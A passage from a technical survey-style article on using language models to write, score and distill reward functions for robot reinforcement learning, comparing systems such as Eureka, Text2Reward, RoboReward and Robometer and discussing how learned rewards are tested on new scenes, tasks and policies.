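6. A person watches a video of the trained agent and comments on it. GPT-4 rewrites the code, and training starts again.

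The paper's example comment is "keep the chair standing". The code measures the chair's tilt. Below 36 degrees, the robot can earn 2 points for keeping its gripper near the chair, and above 36 degrees it loses 5 points. GPT-4 generated all of these numbers.

Xie and colleagues compared the generated rewards with expert-written rewards on 17 simulated manipulation tasks, with five training runs for each. On 13 tasks, agents trained with the generated rewards did about as well or better, even though the researchers had tuned the training settings for the expert rewards. The generated rewards in this comparison did not use comments. The system also taught simulated robots six new movements, such as a backflip, with success rates between 94% and 100%. The researchers judged success from videos because they had no expert rewards for these movements.

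Text2Reward tested written comments on two tasks. In the first, an agent had to stack one cube on another, and some of the initial rewards taught it nothing. With fewer than three rounds of comments, success rose from 0 to almost 100%. In the second, a four-legged robot had to lie down. It lay the wrong way up until the comment "the Ant's torso should be top down, not bottom up" fixed that. The cube comments helped the agent reach a fixed goal, while the torso comment changed what counted as success. Text2Reward can handle both kinds of comment because the agent trains on the generated code itself, so no separate task reward can cancel out a correction. The researchers wrote the comments themselves, looking only at the video and the learning curve, not the code.

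The other early system, Eureka, by Ma and colleagues, finds reward functions by search. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, describe its three parts. GPT-4 reads the simulator's source code and writes a batch of reward functions. Eureka trains an agent on each function and keeps the most promising function. It then summarises the training in words, including how each term of the reward changed, and GPT-4 uses the summary to write the next batch. According to *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Eureka tries hundreds of candidates this way.

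Eureka picks the most promising candidate using a measure of success that a person has to supply. This matters for unseen states. If the measure for the coffee robot were cups delivered per hour, the search would favour any reward that sent the robot straight across the bedroom carpet, the quickest route. Testing hundreds of candidates would not help, because the measure does not count stains.

Cardenoso and Caarls built LEARN-Opt, a system in which the language model writes both the reward and the measure used to test it, from a description of the robot and the goal. They report results comparable to Eureka's or better. They also found that the average generated reward fails, so the system has to run several times to find a good one. Letting the model write its own measure saves work, but the same mistake can then affect both the reward and the measure. If the model leaves the carpet out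 of the reward, it will probably leave it out of the measure too.

### A reward function for the coffee robot

A language model might write a function like this after the owner says "Not over the rug with that, go round". The state has three variables: whether the robot has delivered the cup, whether it is on the rug, and whether it is holding a drink.

```python
def reward(before, after):
    r = 0.0
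    if after.delivered:
        r += 1.0
    if after.on_rug and not before.on_rug and after.holding_drink:
        r -= 0.1
    return r
```

The robot gets a reward of 1 for a delivery and loses 0.1 each time it carries a drink onto the rug. The owner could have meant that nothing may cross this rug (reading A), that no drink may cross it (B), or that no drink may cross anything that stains (C).

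| Situation | Penalty in the code | Readings under which this is right |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee over the rug, approached from the window | 0.1 | A, B and C |
| Dry towel over the rug | none | B and C |
| Coffee over the bedroom carpet | none | A and B |

The function handles the new approach to the rug correctly because `on_rug` is true from any direction, whereas a network might first need examples from several sides. A major strength of code is that it gives the right answer in every state when it has the right variables.

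On both the bedroom carpet and the kitchen tiles, `on_rug` is false and `holding_drink` is true, so the function must give the same value for both. If the owner is worried about stains, the language model could interpret her feedback correctly and still be unable to write reading C, because no variable records whether a surface stains. Telling the robot "coffee stains carpets too" wouldn't help either, because the model couldn't express that information with the available variables.

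If the state included the robot's coordinates, the model could ban the part of the flat where the carpet lies, but that would work only until the owner moved house. It would be better to replace `on_rug` with a variable called `floor_stains`. The same function would then implement reading C in any home, as long as something set the variable correctly for each floor. Extending the reward would become a matter of recognising floors that stain, which is easier to test.

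### Diagnosing a reward that fails

Faulty reward code can also fail in states that everyone anticipated. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* found that most failures of generated rewards were of two types. In *reward flooding*, small rewards on every step add up to more than the reward for completing the task. One reward function gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent walked in circles and solved the task about 5% of the time. In the other type, the language model got details of the simulator wrong, such as which number stands for which action. Occasionally the shaping reward was too small to have a noticeable effect.

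The researchers used these failures to build a repair loop. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes a reward, and an agent trains on it for 500 episodes. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, the program warns that the agent may be collecting rewards without completing the task. If both figures are below 0.1, it warns that the shaping may be too weak. Haiku receives the warning, its old code and the results, and revises the reward up to three times. A new agent then trains for 3,000 episodes.

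The study covers 13 environments. Nine are grid worlds, where an agent may have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The other four involve simulated arms and legs. This table gives success rates for five of the grid worlds, averaged over 10 runs:

| Grid world | No shaping | One attempt | With revisions | Reward written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
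| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

Generated rewards can make a nearly impossible task easy, but they can also do worse than no shaping. The 58.3% average for a single attempt on DoorKey has a standard deviation of 47 points, so most runs must have ended near 0% or near 100%. When the researchers trained five agents on each of five generated rewards, they attributed 96% of the variation on that task to differences between the rewards, with an interval from 66% to 100%.

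How much of the improvement came from the diagnosis is less clear. The version with revisions also had a better prompt, which listed common mistakes. On KeyCorridor, revisions based on bare results reached 11.5%, adding the list raised this to 70.7%, and adding the warnings raised it to 86.7%. The last step is not statistically significant. When the researchers gave the single attempt the same full instructions as well, revisions helped some models on some tasks:

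| Model | DoorKey 8×8, one attempt → revised | KeyCorridor, one attempt → revised |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% → 94.6% | 52.1% → 46.5% |
| Opus 5 | 91.1% → 99.9% | 84.2% → 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% → 99.6% | 62.7% → 77.9% |

None of these six differences is significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A small Eureka-style search with the same number of model calls and training episodes did at least as well as Haiku's revisions, reaching 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor. Most of the benefit may come from telling a good model in advance what tends to go wrong.

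The 86.7% on KeyCorridor also looks lucky. Smaller reruns with the default settings, of three to five runs each, averaged between 35% and 71%. One of those reruns averaged 55.2%, and when the researchers removed a field that described events in words, the average rose to 86.8%. From the generated code, they suspect that the descriptions led Haiku to write overly specific rules. The result is noisy, but it is a reason not to try to fix the coffee robot's reward by giving the language model every possible variable.

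The warnings failed on two tasks where simulated robots run or hop. These tasks have no pass mark, so the program always recorded 0% success and warned about reward hacking, which led Haiku to remove parts of the reward that worked. On the hopping task, the repair loop scored 525, compared with 882 for an agent that trained for longer on the standard reward.

Like Eureka's search, this kind of diagnosis can miss problems that the task reward doesn't measure. If the task reward counts deliveries, a robot that carries coffee over the bedroom carpet still has a high reward and success rate, so no warning appears. The study measures success in the last 100 training episodes, on the tasks for which Haiku wrote the rewards. The researchers say it doesn't test new families of tasks.

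### Uncertainty about code

Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, adds a measure of uncertainty to generated code. For a walking robot, the language model might write a reward with separate terms for speed, stability and smoothness. The system has the model write each term several times, compares the versions, and gives the term the score

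U = 1 − max(textual similarity, semantic similarity)

Textual similarity compares the code character by character, and semantic similarity compares numerical summaries of what it does. Two versions that look different but do nearly the same thing might score 0.4 on the first measure and 0.9 on the second, which gives U = 0.1. The language model rewrites the terms with high scores. The program then tunes the numbers in each term separately, using a search method that chooses each trial based on earlier ones, and adds the terms together.

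Mo tested the system on nine robot control tasks and 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands, such as passing an object from one hand to the other. Five agents trained on each final reward:

| Reward | Nine control tasks (person's reward = 1) | Success on 20 two-handed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.00 | 10.4% |
| Written by a person | 1.00 | 45.9% |
| Eureka | 2.66 | 55.3% |
| Text2Reward | 2.78 | 56.9% |
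| Chain of Uncertain Rewards | 5.62 | 65.6% |

The score of 5.62 is twice that of the next best system, and the paper doesn't really explain why. Tuning the terms separately improved the control score by 12.4% over tuning them together. The uncertainty score mainly reduced training, reaching the same performance in 20% fewer iterations. Neither effect is close to a doubling. The table also has no error bars, and it uses the best of 10 checkpoints from each run, which favours rewards whose results fluctuate a lot. The comparison on the two-handed tasks seems more believable because the gap is smaller and a success rate can't exceed 100% on any one easy task.

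U measures how much the language model's output varies across repeated attempts, so a reward with low uncertainty can still be wrong. If the model wrote the rug penalty in nearly the same way five times, U would be close to zero even if `on_rug` were the wrong variable. Mo's tests use the same tasks for design and evaluation, so they don't show how well the rewards work on other tasks.

### Progress through a task in stages

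Writing one formula for a long job is hard, so Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, have GPT-4o split it into stages. In a single answer, the model writes three things:

- a list of stages in a verb-and-noun format, such as "Move to object" and "Grasp object"
- a function Ψ(s) that works out from the state which stage the robot is in
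- a function Φ(s) that measures progress through the whole task

The program uses Φ as a potential and adds a bonus for success:

reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + bonus if the task is complete

Ψ depends only on the state, so each state has a single progress score. This avoids the fault in Hounwanou and colleagues' subgoal scheme, where a state could have one score on arrival and another on departure. However, the guarantee for potential-based shaping also requires Φ to be zero when an attempt ends, and the printed formula doesn't set it to zero. Along with the state, the agent receives the name of its current stage, encoded as numbers.

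Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated robot arms in two collections of tasks, Meta-World and ManiSkill, with five runs per experiment. They compared it with Text2Reward, expert rewards, and ELLM, which rewards an agent for completing stages suggested by a language model. The method did best on nearly every task. On two of the hardest, picking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, it reached almost 100% success while the baselines stayed below 15%. It still beat Text2Reward when the agent didn't receive the stage names, so that extra input can't explain the whole difference.

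In the most instructive comparison, the agent received Φ(s) itself as its reward, without the subtraction. Its success rate first rose and then fell, while its total reward kept rising. Some attempts earned a high reward and still failed. An agent that stops just before the end can collect nearly the maximum reward on every remaining step, so this is probably the same fault that made the robot keep stepping in and out of the hall.

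The paper also reports a generalisation test in which agents trained to open a tap tried to close a drawer, press a button and press the button on a coffee machine, without further training. Every method performed worse on the new tasks, but the paper's method lost the least performance. This test measures only how well the policy generalises. Testing whether the *reward* extends to drawers would require training an agent on a drawer with the tap's progress function, which would presumably be useless there. In normal use GPT-4o would write a new function, which is a reasonable way to handle new tasks as long as someone notices that the task is new.

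### Asking for a verdict every few steps

A fixed formula can't change how it scores the bedroom carpet, but a language model might if the program queried it there. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning of Robotic Manipulations via Feedback from Large Language Models* (Chu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tests a system called Lafite-RL, in which a language model scores a robot's movements directly. The user writes one prompt about the scene and another about how to judge the robot. Every four steps, the program describes the robot's latest movement in words and gives the coordinates of the gripper and the objects. The language model identifies the current phase of the task and labels the movement a "good move" or a "bad move". The program searches the answer for those words and adds 1 or −1 to the task reward, or 0 if it finds neither.

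The language model was Vicuna-13B, which is small and weak by current standards. The tasks were to push buttons and to take an umbrella out of a stand, and the baseline was the same learning algorithm with only the task reward. Each experiment had three runs. After training, Chu and colleagues tested the agents on 100 attempts:

| Task | With verdicts | Task reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Push buttons | 70.3% | 41.6% |
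| Take out the umbrella | 68.7% | 26.1% |

These verdicts are not potential-based, so in principle an agent could collect praise instead of finishing. But an attempt lasts at most 100 steps, which allows 25 verdicts, so even constant praise would earn only 25 points, compared with 100 for reaching the goal.

The buttons and umbrellas appeared in new places at the start of each attempt, so the language model was judging movements that nobody had labelled. Chu and colleagues didn't measure how often its judgments were right, and the final test didn't use the language model. The success rates therefore show that a trained policy can handle new positions, but not whether the judgments were right everywhere or only often enough to help.

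For the coffee robot, the program could put the owner's remark in the prompt and report: "The robot has carried coffee from the hall onto the bedroom carpet." A language model might well rate that as a bad move, because it can draw on the knowledge that coffee stains carpets. Of the three routes, only this one can use such knowledge when the new state appears. But the description has to include the floor. Lafite-RL describes the gripper and the objects, and a report that the robot has moved half a metre to the left, like `on_rug`, contains no information about stains.

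The fixed score of 1 also does not reflect how serious a mistake is. The robot would lose one point whether it approached the sofa slightly clumsily or stained a wool carpet with coffee.

### Turning shaky comparisons into a potential

Language models can often say which of two states is better when they couldn't put a sensible number on either. Lin (2025), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models*, builds a distilled reward model from such comparisons. The program samples pairs of consecutive states and asks a language model which is closer to completing the task. A network then learns a score σ for each state. It treats the probability that the model prefers state b to state a as

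P(b over a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(σ(b) − σ(a))))

so a larger difference in score means a more confident preference. The agent's reward is the change in score as it moves from one state to the next. The network can score any state, including ones that the language model never ranked.

The point of using the change shows up when the language model contradicts itself. Suppose the program repeats each comparison ten times. For a single pair, training pushes the difference in scores towards ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of answers that favour b:

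| Answers favouring b | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 2.2 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.8 |
| 5 of 10 | 0 |
| 1 of 10 | −2.2 |

If the model is only guessing, the difference in σ between the two states is zero, and the robot gets no reward for the move. Earlier methods used σ itself as the reward. Both states could then still have high scores, and the robot would collect that reward for as long as it stayed in either one.

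Lin compared this method with common baselines in three grid worlds and in simulated movement tasks, with five runs for each single-query experiment. Agents trained with the method learned faster and earned higher returns than the baselines, even when many of the rankings were wrong. A version for teams of agents, in which the language model ranks states from each agent's point of view, was run three times in each of three environments.

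The method protects against errors that vary from one answer to the next, but not against a mistake the model makes every time. For example, if the route across the bedroom carpet is shorter, a model asked ten times whether the coffee is closer to the sofa in the hall or to the middle of the carpet will choose the carpet every time. The score then rises steeply as the robot walks onto the carpet.

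The reward that Lin and colleagues proposed in 2024, which uses the same score differences, also lacks the full guarantee. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), it departs from the standard framework and can teach suboptimal policies. It also needs someone to describe each state in words. VLM-PBRS, the system in the 2026 paper, avoids both problems by comparing pictures and keeping a separate task reward.

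After some initial exploration, VLM-PBRS picks random pairs of images from the agent's experience. A small vision-language model receives each pair with a short description of the goal, describes how the images differ, and says which is closer to the goal or that it has no preference. A network r learns from these answers, and the potential is

Φ(s) = 0.9 / (1 + exp(−r(s)))

except in states where an attempt ends, where it is zero. The goal is worth 1, so the factor of 0.9 makes the last step rewarding. If the state just before the goal has a potential of 0.8, reaching the goal gives 1 + 0 − 0.8 = 0.2. With an unbounded potential of 1.5 the same step would give −0.5, and an agent that hadn't yet learned how the rewards add up might avoid it.

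As the agent explores, the program labels new images, retrains the network and recomputes the shaping rewards of stored steps. The researchers tested this on Meta-World and on a simulated kitchen with a robot arm. They report that it made learning more efficient and was robust to reward hacking. More accurate labels helped more, but imperfect ones were still useful. They contrast their method with RL-VLM-F, an earlier system in which the agent trains directly on the network's output, so a wrong label can change the agent's goal.

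Repeated labelling also means that new states don't stay unseen for long. When the agent reaches a new part of the kitchen, images of it enter the pool, and the vision-language model soon judges some of them. The network has to extrapolate only until the next batch. This is sensible for training, but it means we can't judge from success at the end how well the network would do with a fixed set of labels.

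Images would at least show the bedroom carpet, so nobody would have to define a variable for it. The vision-language model might even prefer the image with the coffee over the tiles rather than the carpet. But this system would put that preference into the potential, which is the wrong place for the owner's correction.

### Choosing a route

The routes differ greatly in how often they need the language model. These figures follow from the settings of three of the studies:

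| Route | Calls to the language model | What the carpet needs |
|---|---|---|
| Code, in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* | 1 to 4 per reward | a variable for floors that stain |
| Distilled, in Lin's five-query experiments | 5,000 to 11,000 per reward | labelled states that differ in whether the floor stains |
| Direct scoring, in Lafite-RL | up to 50,000 per training run | a description that mentions the floor |

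Klissarov and colleagues (2025) compared several of these approaches in a study summarised in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. Learning a reward model from a language model's preferences worked best, although the rewards were noisy and sometimes encouraged unwanted behaviour. Rewards written as code fitted the task fairly well but needed a useful symbolic description of the environment, which is the problem with `on_rug`. Asking the model directly for a numerical reward was too crude for complex environments. They also found language models unreliable at reasoning about how actions would affect an environment.

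That ranking may not hold for a flat with one rug and one carpet, where a designer could combine the routes. The program could show a vision-language model each floor once, ask whether coffee would stain it, and store the answer as `floor_stains`. The code would then give the same reward every time the robot crossed that floor, and a new home would need perhaps half a dozen calls instead of 50,000. The owner could also read and correct the list of floors, which she can't do with a network's weights.

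## Held-out tests: rewards applied to new scenes, tasks and learners

Researchers can't read a learned reward from a network's weights, so they test it in new situations. They can test the reward model on recordings left out of its training, use it to train a policy on a new task, or train a new policy from scratch using only the finished reward. Each test is more severe than the one before, but even the last can miss a bad reward.

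### Three tests and what they miss

For the first test, researchers keep some recordings out of training, run the reward model on them and compare its scores with labels from people or a simulator. Suppose a model for the coffee robot scores 99 out of 100 recordings correctly, but gives full reward in the last one to a robot that balances the cup on the arm of the sofa. Even with such a low error rate, that mistake can matter because a robot in training repeats whatever earns the most reward. If the armrest is easier to reach than the owner's hand, leaving the cup there can become the robot's normal behaviour, which recordings of other robots wouldn't show.

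The second test trains a policy on a task absent from the reward model's training data, so the reward has to work in whatever states the policy reaches. A flawed reward can still pass if the policy starts out competent. Most of these experiments improve a policy that has already learned to reach and grasp from demonstrations, and such a policy may never try the odd behaviour that the reward overrates. A sound reward can also fail, for example because the learning algorithm explores badly.

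The *retraining test* trains a new policy from scratch on the finished reward. It matters most when the reward model and the policy developed together, as in VLM-PBRS, where images from the agent's own exploration become training data for the reward network. Suppose the first robot wandered onto the balcony early in training and then learned to stay away. The network then trains mostly on indoor images, and its score for the balcony can drift upwards without affecting that robot. A new robot hasn't learned to avoid the balcony, so it may go out there and stay. Retraining in the same flat doesn't show how the reward works in another flat, so the strictest version would use a new policy and a new task together.

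Like Eureka's search, all three tests depend on someone's definition of success, so a reward that ignores stains can pass all three if that definition ignores them too.

### Where a reward model gets its failures

A reward model has to recognise failure, but robot datasets contain mostly successful demonstrations. Three reward models from 2026, which all take a written task and images of the robot as input, address this shortage of failure examples in different ways.

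Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, turned successes into failures by changing the instruction. If a video shows a robot putting a pepper into a pot on the stove, a language model might write the new command "clean the pot on the stove", and the video would get the lowest score. If the command were to put the pepper on a shelf, the video would get partial credit because the robot moved the pepper. The researchers also cut successful videos so that they end before the robot has finished. A vision-language model then checked these examples and rejected inconsistent ones. The training data also includes real successes and failures from RoboArena, a project in which people scored attempts by one type of robot.

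In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model on real failures from many sources. The model was shown a failure and a success at the same task and learned which was better, so the researchers didn't have to estimate the robot's progress at each moment of a failed attempt, which is hard to do. For successful recordings, they labelled progress as rising evenly from 0 to 1. They also paired videos with the wrong instruction, which should earn 0 throughout, and played parts of successful videos backwards, so that progress falls. They reduced every video to eight frames to stop the model from using length as a sign of quality.

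In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took eleven evenly spaced frames from each recording and labelled them with progress values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The method needs no human labels, but it assumes every moment brings the robot closer to its goal. If a robot waited ten seconds for a door to open, its labelled progress would rise the whole time. The paper describes no synthetic failures.

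| | RoboReward | Robometer | Large Reward Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 to 5 for a whole attempt | progress and success at each frame, plus a choice between two attempts | three separate models, for progress, completion and which of two frames is closer to the goal |
| Training data | 45,072 scored examples | over 1 million recordings, 21 types of robot | frames from 24 data sets |
| Failures | changed instructions, shortened videos, some real failures | real failures, wrong instructions, reversed videos | none described |
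| Held-out recordings | 2,831 examples with new task descriptions | 976 recordings from new scenes at three institutions | evaluation sets described only as held out |

### Accuracy on recordings

The larger version of RoboReward, with 8 billion parameters, missed the correct score by an average of 0.665 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.892 for the vision-language model it was built from and 0.691 for GPT-5 mini, the best of the general models. RoboReward's error varied widely, reaching 1.394 on recordings of one two-armed robot.

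Lee and colleagues kept the task descriptions in the test separate from those in training, but a robot, room or camera angle could appear in both. The test also favours models trained on their synthetic failures, because outside RoboArena every failure in it was made by the same method, even if a person had checked it. When they trained the smaller version without synthetic failures, its overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. On RoboArena, where the failures really happened, that version did slightly better (0.797 compared with 0.806). The synthetic examples clearly help a model recognise more failures of the same kind on many robots, but it is less clear that they help with real failures.

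Robometer's test on new scenes was harder, because three of the six embodiments (robots or human hands) were absent from the training data. Liang and colleagues report two measures. The first, *value order correlation* (VOC), is the correlation between predicted reward and time in successful recordings, where 1 is perfect. Robometer scored 0.94, but a program that ignored the video and returned the fraction of time elapsed would score 1. A high VOC alone is therefore weak evidence that a reward model can judge progress from the video.

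The second measure, Kendall's τ, compares the final scores of failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

A reward that only tracked elapsed time would do badly on this test, because failed attempts take time too. Robometer scored 0.64 (0.66 in the paper's text), which would mean it ordered 82% of the pairs correctly if there were no ties. The best RoboReward model scored 0.50. The comparison may slightly favour Robometer, because RoboReward has only five possible scores and so will produce more ties, which add nothing to the numerator of the metric.

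The two measures separate most clearly when the researchers remove parts of the method:

| Version, tested on new scenes | VOC | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons between attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With real failures as well | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Same training, smaller network without vision-language pretraining | 0.51 | 0.01 |

VOC hardly changes across the first three rows, while the ability to tell good attempts from bad ones doubles. In the last row, a smaller network trained on the million recordings learned nothing that carried over to new scenes. Much of what transfers therefore probably comes from the pretrained vision-language model.

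The progress model from Wu and colleagues looks weak on its own recordings. Its average error was 0.302 on a scale from 0 to 1, down from 0.378 before training. If the test frames were spread evenly over the eleven labels, as the sampling method suggests, a program that always answered 0.5 would have an average error of 0.273. The model was within 0.2 of the label more often than that program would be, 50.6% of the time compared with 45.5%. Training barely improved the completion model, which went from 69.2% to 69.4%. However, these figures measure agreement with elapsed time, so a model that correctly showed no progress while the robot waited at the door would score worse.

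### Policies trained with these rewards

Lee and colleagues and Liang and colleagues both tried their rewards on real robot arms, using an algorithm that steers a pretrained policy towards higher rewards. Each figure is the success rate over 20 trials:

| Task | Before | RoboReward | Other learned reward | Human reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy monkey on a towel | 5% | 50% | 10% (Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5) | 75% |
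| Open a drawer | 10% | 80% | 45% (Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5) | 90% |
| One-stage task | 20% | 55% | 85% (Robometer) | – |
| Two-stage task | 20% | 20% | 70% (Robometer) | – |

The first two rows are from Lee and colleagues, who report that neither task appeared in RoboReward's training data. With 20 trials, a measured success rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 27% to 73%, so the gaps to the human reward are rough estimates. The improvements over the starting policies are too large to be explained by chance in the final trials.

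The last two rows are from Liang and colleagues, who used the smaller version of RoboReward. It often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, so the program ended the attempt early and the robot learned to repeat the mistake. This is surprising because RoboReward was trained on thousands of videos with mismatched instructions. One possible reason is that those videos show a robot competently doing something else, while a policy in training makes clumsier mistakes.

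Liang and colleagues also tested Robometer on an arm that wasn't in its training data. The policy learned only from a fixed set of good and bad recordings, and it succeeded 2.4 times as often with Robometer's rewards as with the best alternative.

Wu and colleagues compared several reward models on ManiSkill3, a set of simulated tasks that was not among their training sources. The starting policy succeeded 55.6% of the time. After further training, the success rate was 53.4% with the 8-billion-parameter RoboReward, 57.4% with Robometer, 58.9% with their own progress model and 60.7% with the simulator's true reward. Each figure comes from a single trained policy, and repeated evaluations varied by 1 to 3 points, so even the order is uncertain. RoboReward was also at a disadvantage because it scores complete attempts but here had to supply a reward every ten steps.

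The progress model rewards the agent for the progress score itself rather than for the change in the score. This kind of reward eventually hurt the agents trained on GPT-4o's progress functions. It may be one reason the gain here was small, although the true reward didn't improve the policy much either.

For real robots, Wu and colleagues used the scores to select training data. They collected 60 attempts per task, scored them, duplicated the best, dropped the worst and trained the policy to imitate what was left. Success rates rose on all four tasks, for example from 38% to 57% for putting a toy giraffe in a bowl and from 8% to 88% for pulling out a tissue. With scores from the untrained vision-language model, the tissue task reached 95%, but drawer opening fell from 47% to 18%. This is a milder test than reinforcement learning, because the policy cannot search for behaviour that the scores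 overrate.

### States outside the training data

A cautious reward model would detect that the bedroom carpet is unlike anything in its training data and give a smaller reward there, or none. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes its model in the title as "OOD-aware" (out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data). The model learns to recognise particular failures, which the researchers created by editing images, but it doesn't measure how unfamiliar a state is.

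The first *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) learned to predict relative progress between two states from 35 million samples. For the new version, Xu and colleagues took frames from successful recordings and had an image editor alter them. Four kinds of edit turn a success into a failure, for example by emptying the gripper or putting the wrong object in it. Four others leave the task unaffected, such as a changed background or a hand that partly blocks the view. The labels extend the usual progress scale below zero. For a frame taken halfway through a task:

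| Version of the frame | Label |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 |
| Background changed | 0.5 |
| Wrong object in the gripper | −0.5 |

While the robot is running, the model compares the current view with the start, the goal and the previous view. If the comparison with the start is negative, the program treats the state as a failure. The program converts the three comparisons into estimates of progress and averages them to get the potential Φ. It then adds the usual shaping term, γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), to the task reward.

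With γ = 0.98, picking up the wrong object lowers the potential from 0.5 to −0.5 and gives a shaping reward of 0.98 × (−0.5) − 0.5 = −0.99. Putting it down and picking up the right one at the same stage of the task gives 0.99. The potential is zero at the end of an attempt, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping applies.

If a state is strange in some other way, the model still predicts a number. It would probably treat coffee over the bedroom carpet as a changed background and give full credit for progress, because it was trained to ignore backgrounds. That would be sensible for most tasks but wrong for an owner who cares about stains.

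The test recordings also don't establish how well the model handles new kinds of failure. Xu and colleagues kept all edited versions of a recording together in either the training set or the test set, but both sets contain the same kinds of edit. A more informative test would leave one kind of edit out of training, such as a gripper that never lets go, and check whether the model still recognised it as a failure.

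The training results separate two changes, the edited failures and a set of earlier frames that shows the model what the robot has already done:

| Reward | Three simulated tasks | Insertions by a real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only, with longer training | 85.8% | 48 of 80 |
| Shaping with neither change | 72.2% | 46 of 80 |
| With edited failures | 80.6% | 50 of 80 |
| With earlier frames | 75.1% | 67 of 80 |
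| With both | 86.8% | 71 of 80 |

On the real arm, the edited failures added only four successes out of 80, with or without earlier frames. The earlier frames added 21, because the robot had to insert the same block four times and the second attempt looks just like the third. The edited failures helped more in simulation, but it is uncertain how new the simulated tasks were to the reward model. Those tasks come from RoboTwin, which the paper's appendix lists among the data sets used to create edited failures, while the main text doesn't. Each result comes from a single training run.

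### How common such tests are

The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) sorts evaluations by what they can establish. It doesn't count how many papers run each kind, but its citations give a rough idea. It cites nine works for training policies online with a learned or generated reward, four for testing on unseen tasks, instructions or objects, and two for testing whether a model can detect that it lacks the information to judge. The count of four is too low because it leaves out RoboReward and Robometer. The survey has no category for retraining.

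In their survey, Zhang and colleagues warn against reading too much into any single result, because a policy can improve even if its reward doesn't measure progress faithfully, and an accurate measure of progress can be too noisy or slow for training. "Unseen" in these tests usually refers to the scene or task, but Masked IRL is tested on unseen preferences, where what the user wants is new.

### Earlier experiments on rewards that fail elsewhere

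Even before large language models, researchers worried about rewards that work only where they were learned. The following three studies used neither large language models nor spoken feedback, so they mainly help explain how such failures happen.

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) examined which parts of the input a learned reward depended on. They found that rewards which looked right in training often relied on accidental features of the environment. For example, the coffee robot's reward network might detect a delivery by checking whether the robot blocks the camera's view of the lamp beside the sofa. This rule would match the true reward on every recording from this flat, including held-out ones, because the lamp never moves, but it would fail once the owner replaced the lamp. Adding more recordings of the same room wouldn't reveal the problem.

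McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) made the case for the retraining test in *On the Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They studied rewards learned from choices between attempts, in small tabular environments and simulated movement tasks. Some of these rewards were learned alongside a good policy but couldn't teach a new policy the same behaviour. How badly they failed depended on the design of the reward model and which attempts were in its training data. When a reward and policy are trained together, a good final policy is weak evidence that the final reward is good, because the policy may have learned from earlier versions of the reward.

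In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied rewards learned from demonstrations. If a robot moves to a new flat, its designers can transfer its existing policy or use the learned reward to train it again there. Transferring the reward is better only if it gives useful guidance in situations that no demonstration covered. The researchers found that standard methods gave high rewards close to the demonstrations but little guidance elsewhere. Their own method adjusts the reward until a policy trained on it imitates the demonstrations well. In the harder tests of generalisation, its success rate was more than double that of the standard methods.

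Retraining tests are still rare for rewards based on language. Reward code is the easiest to test this way, because researchers usually finish the code before they train the final agent. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* trained several new agents on each finished reward, but only on the task the model had written it for. There seems to be no published retraining test for reward networks that learn from a language model's judgments while a policy trains, as in VLM-PBRS.

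The closest experiment with a new task comes from Liang and colleagues. They trained a version of Robometer on four groups of simulated tasks, froze it and used it to train policies from scratch on two tasks from a fifth group. Over five runs, these policies needed a quarter to half as much experience as policies trained with only a reward for success. They chose tasks that an agent can eventually learn from the success reward alone, so the result shows that Robometer's reward speeds up learning, but not whether it could teach a task that an agent would otherwise never learn.

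### When accurate rewards led to good policies

Lee and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that accuracy on recordings predicts training results. They used several versions of a reward model, from untrained to fully trained, to train policies on three simulated tasks. Accuracy on held-out recordings correlated with the policies' success at r = 0.83. The more accurate RoboReward also did better than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on the real arm. However, the recordings in the simulations came from the same tasks as the policies, and most of the versions were stages of the same model. The correlation is therefore a good reason to use held-out error to choose a checkpoint, but weaker support for using it to choose between different models for a new kitchen.

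The results on new tasks are mixed. RoboReward had the lowest error of 22 models on its own benchmark, but it did not improve the policy on ManiSkill3. The progress model from Wu and colleagues had an error that a constant guess might beat, yet it led to the highest average success of the learned rewards on ManiSkill3. A separate check on 80 attempts at those tasks helps to explain this, because a policy can learn from a reward that gets the order right even if its values are inaccurate. The model ranked 80% of pairs correctly for the starting policy and 93% for the improved one.

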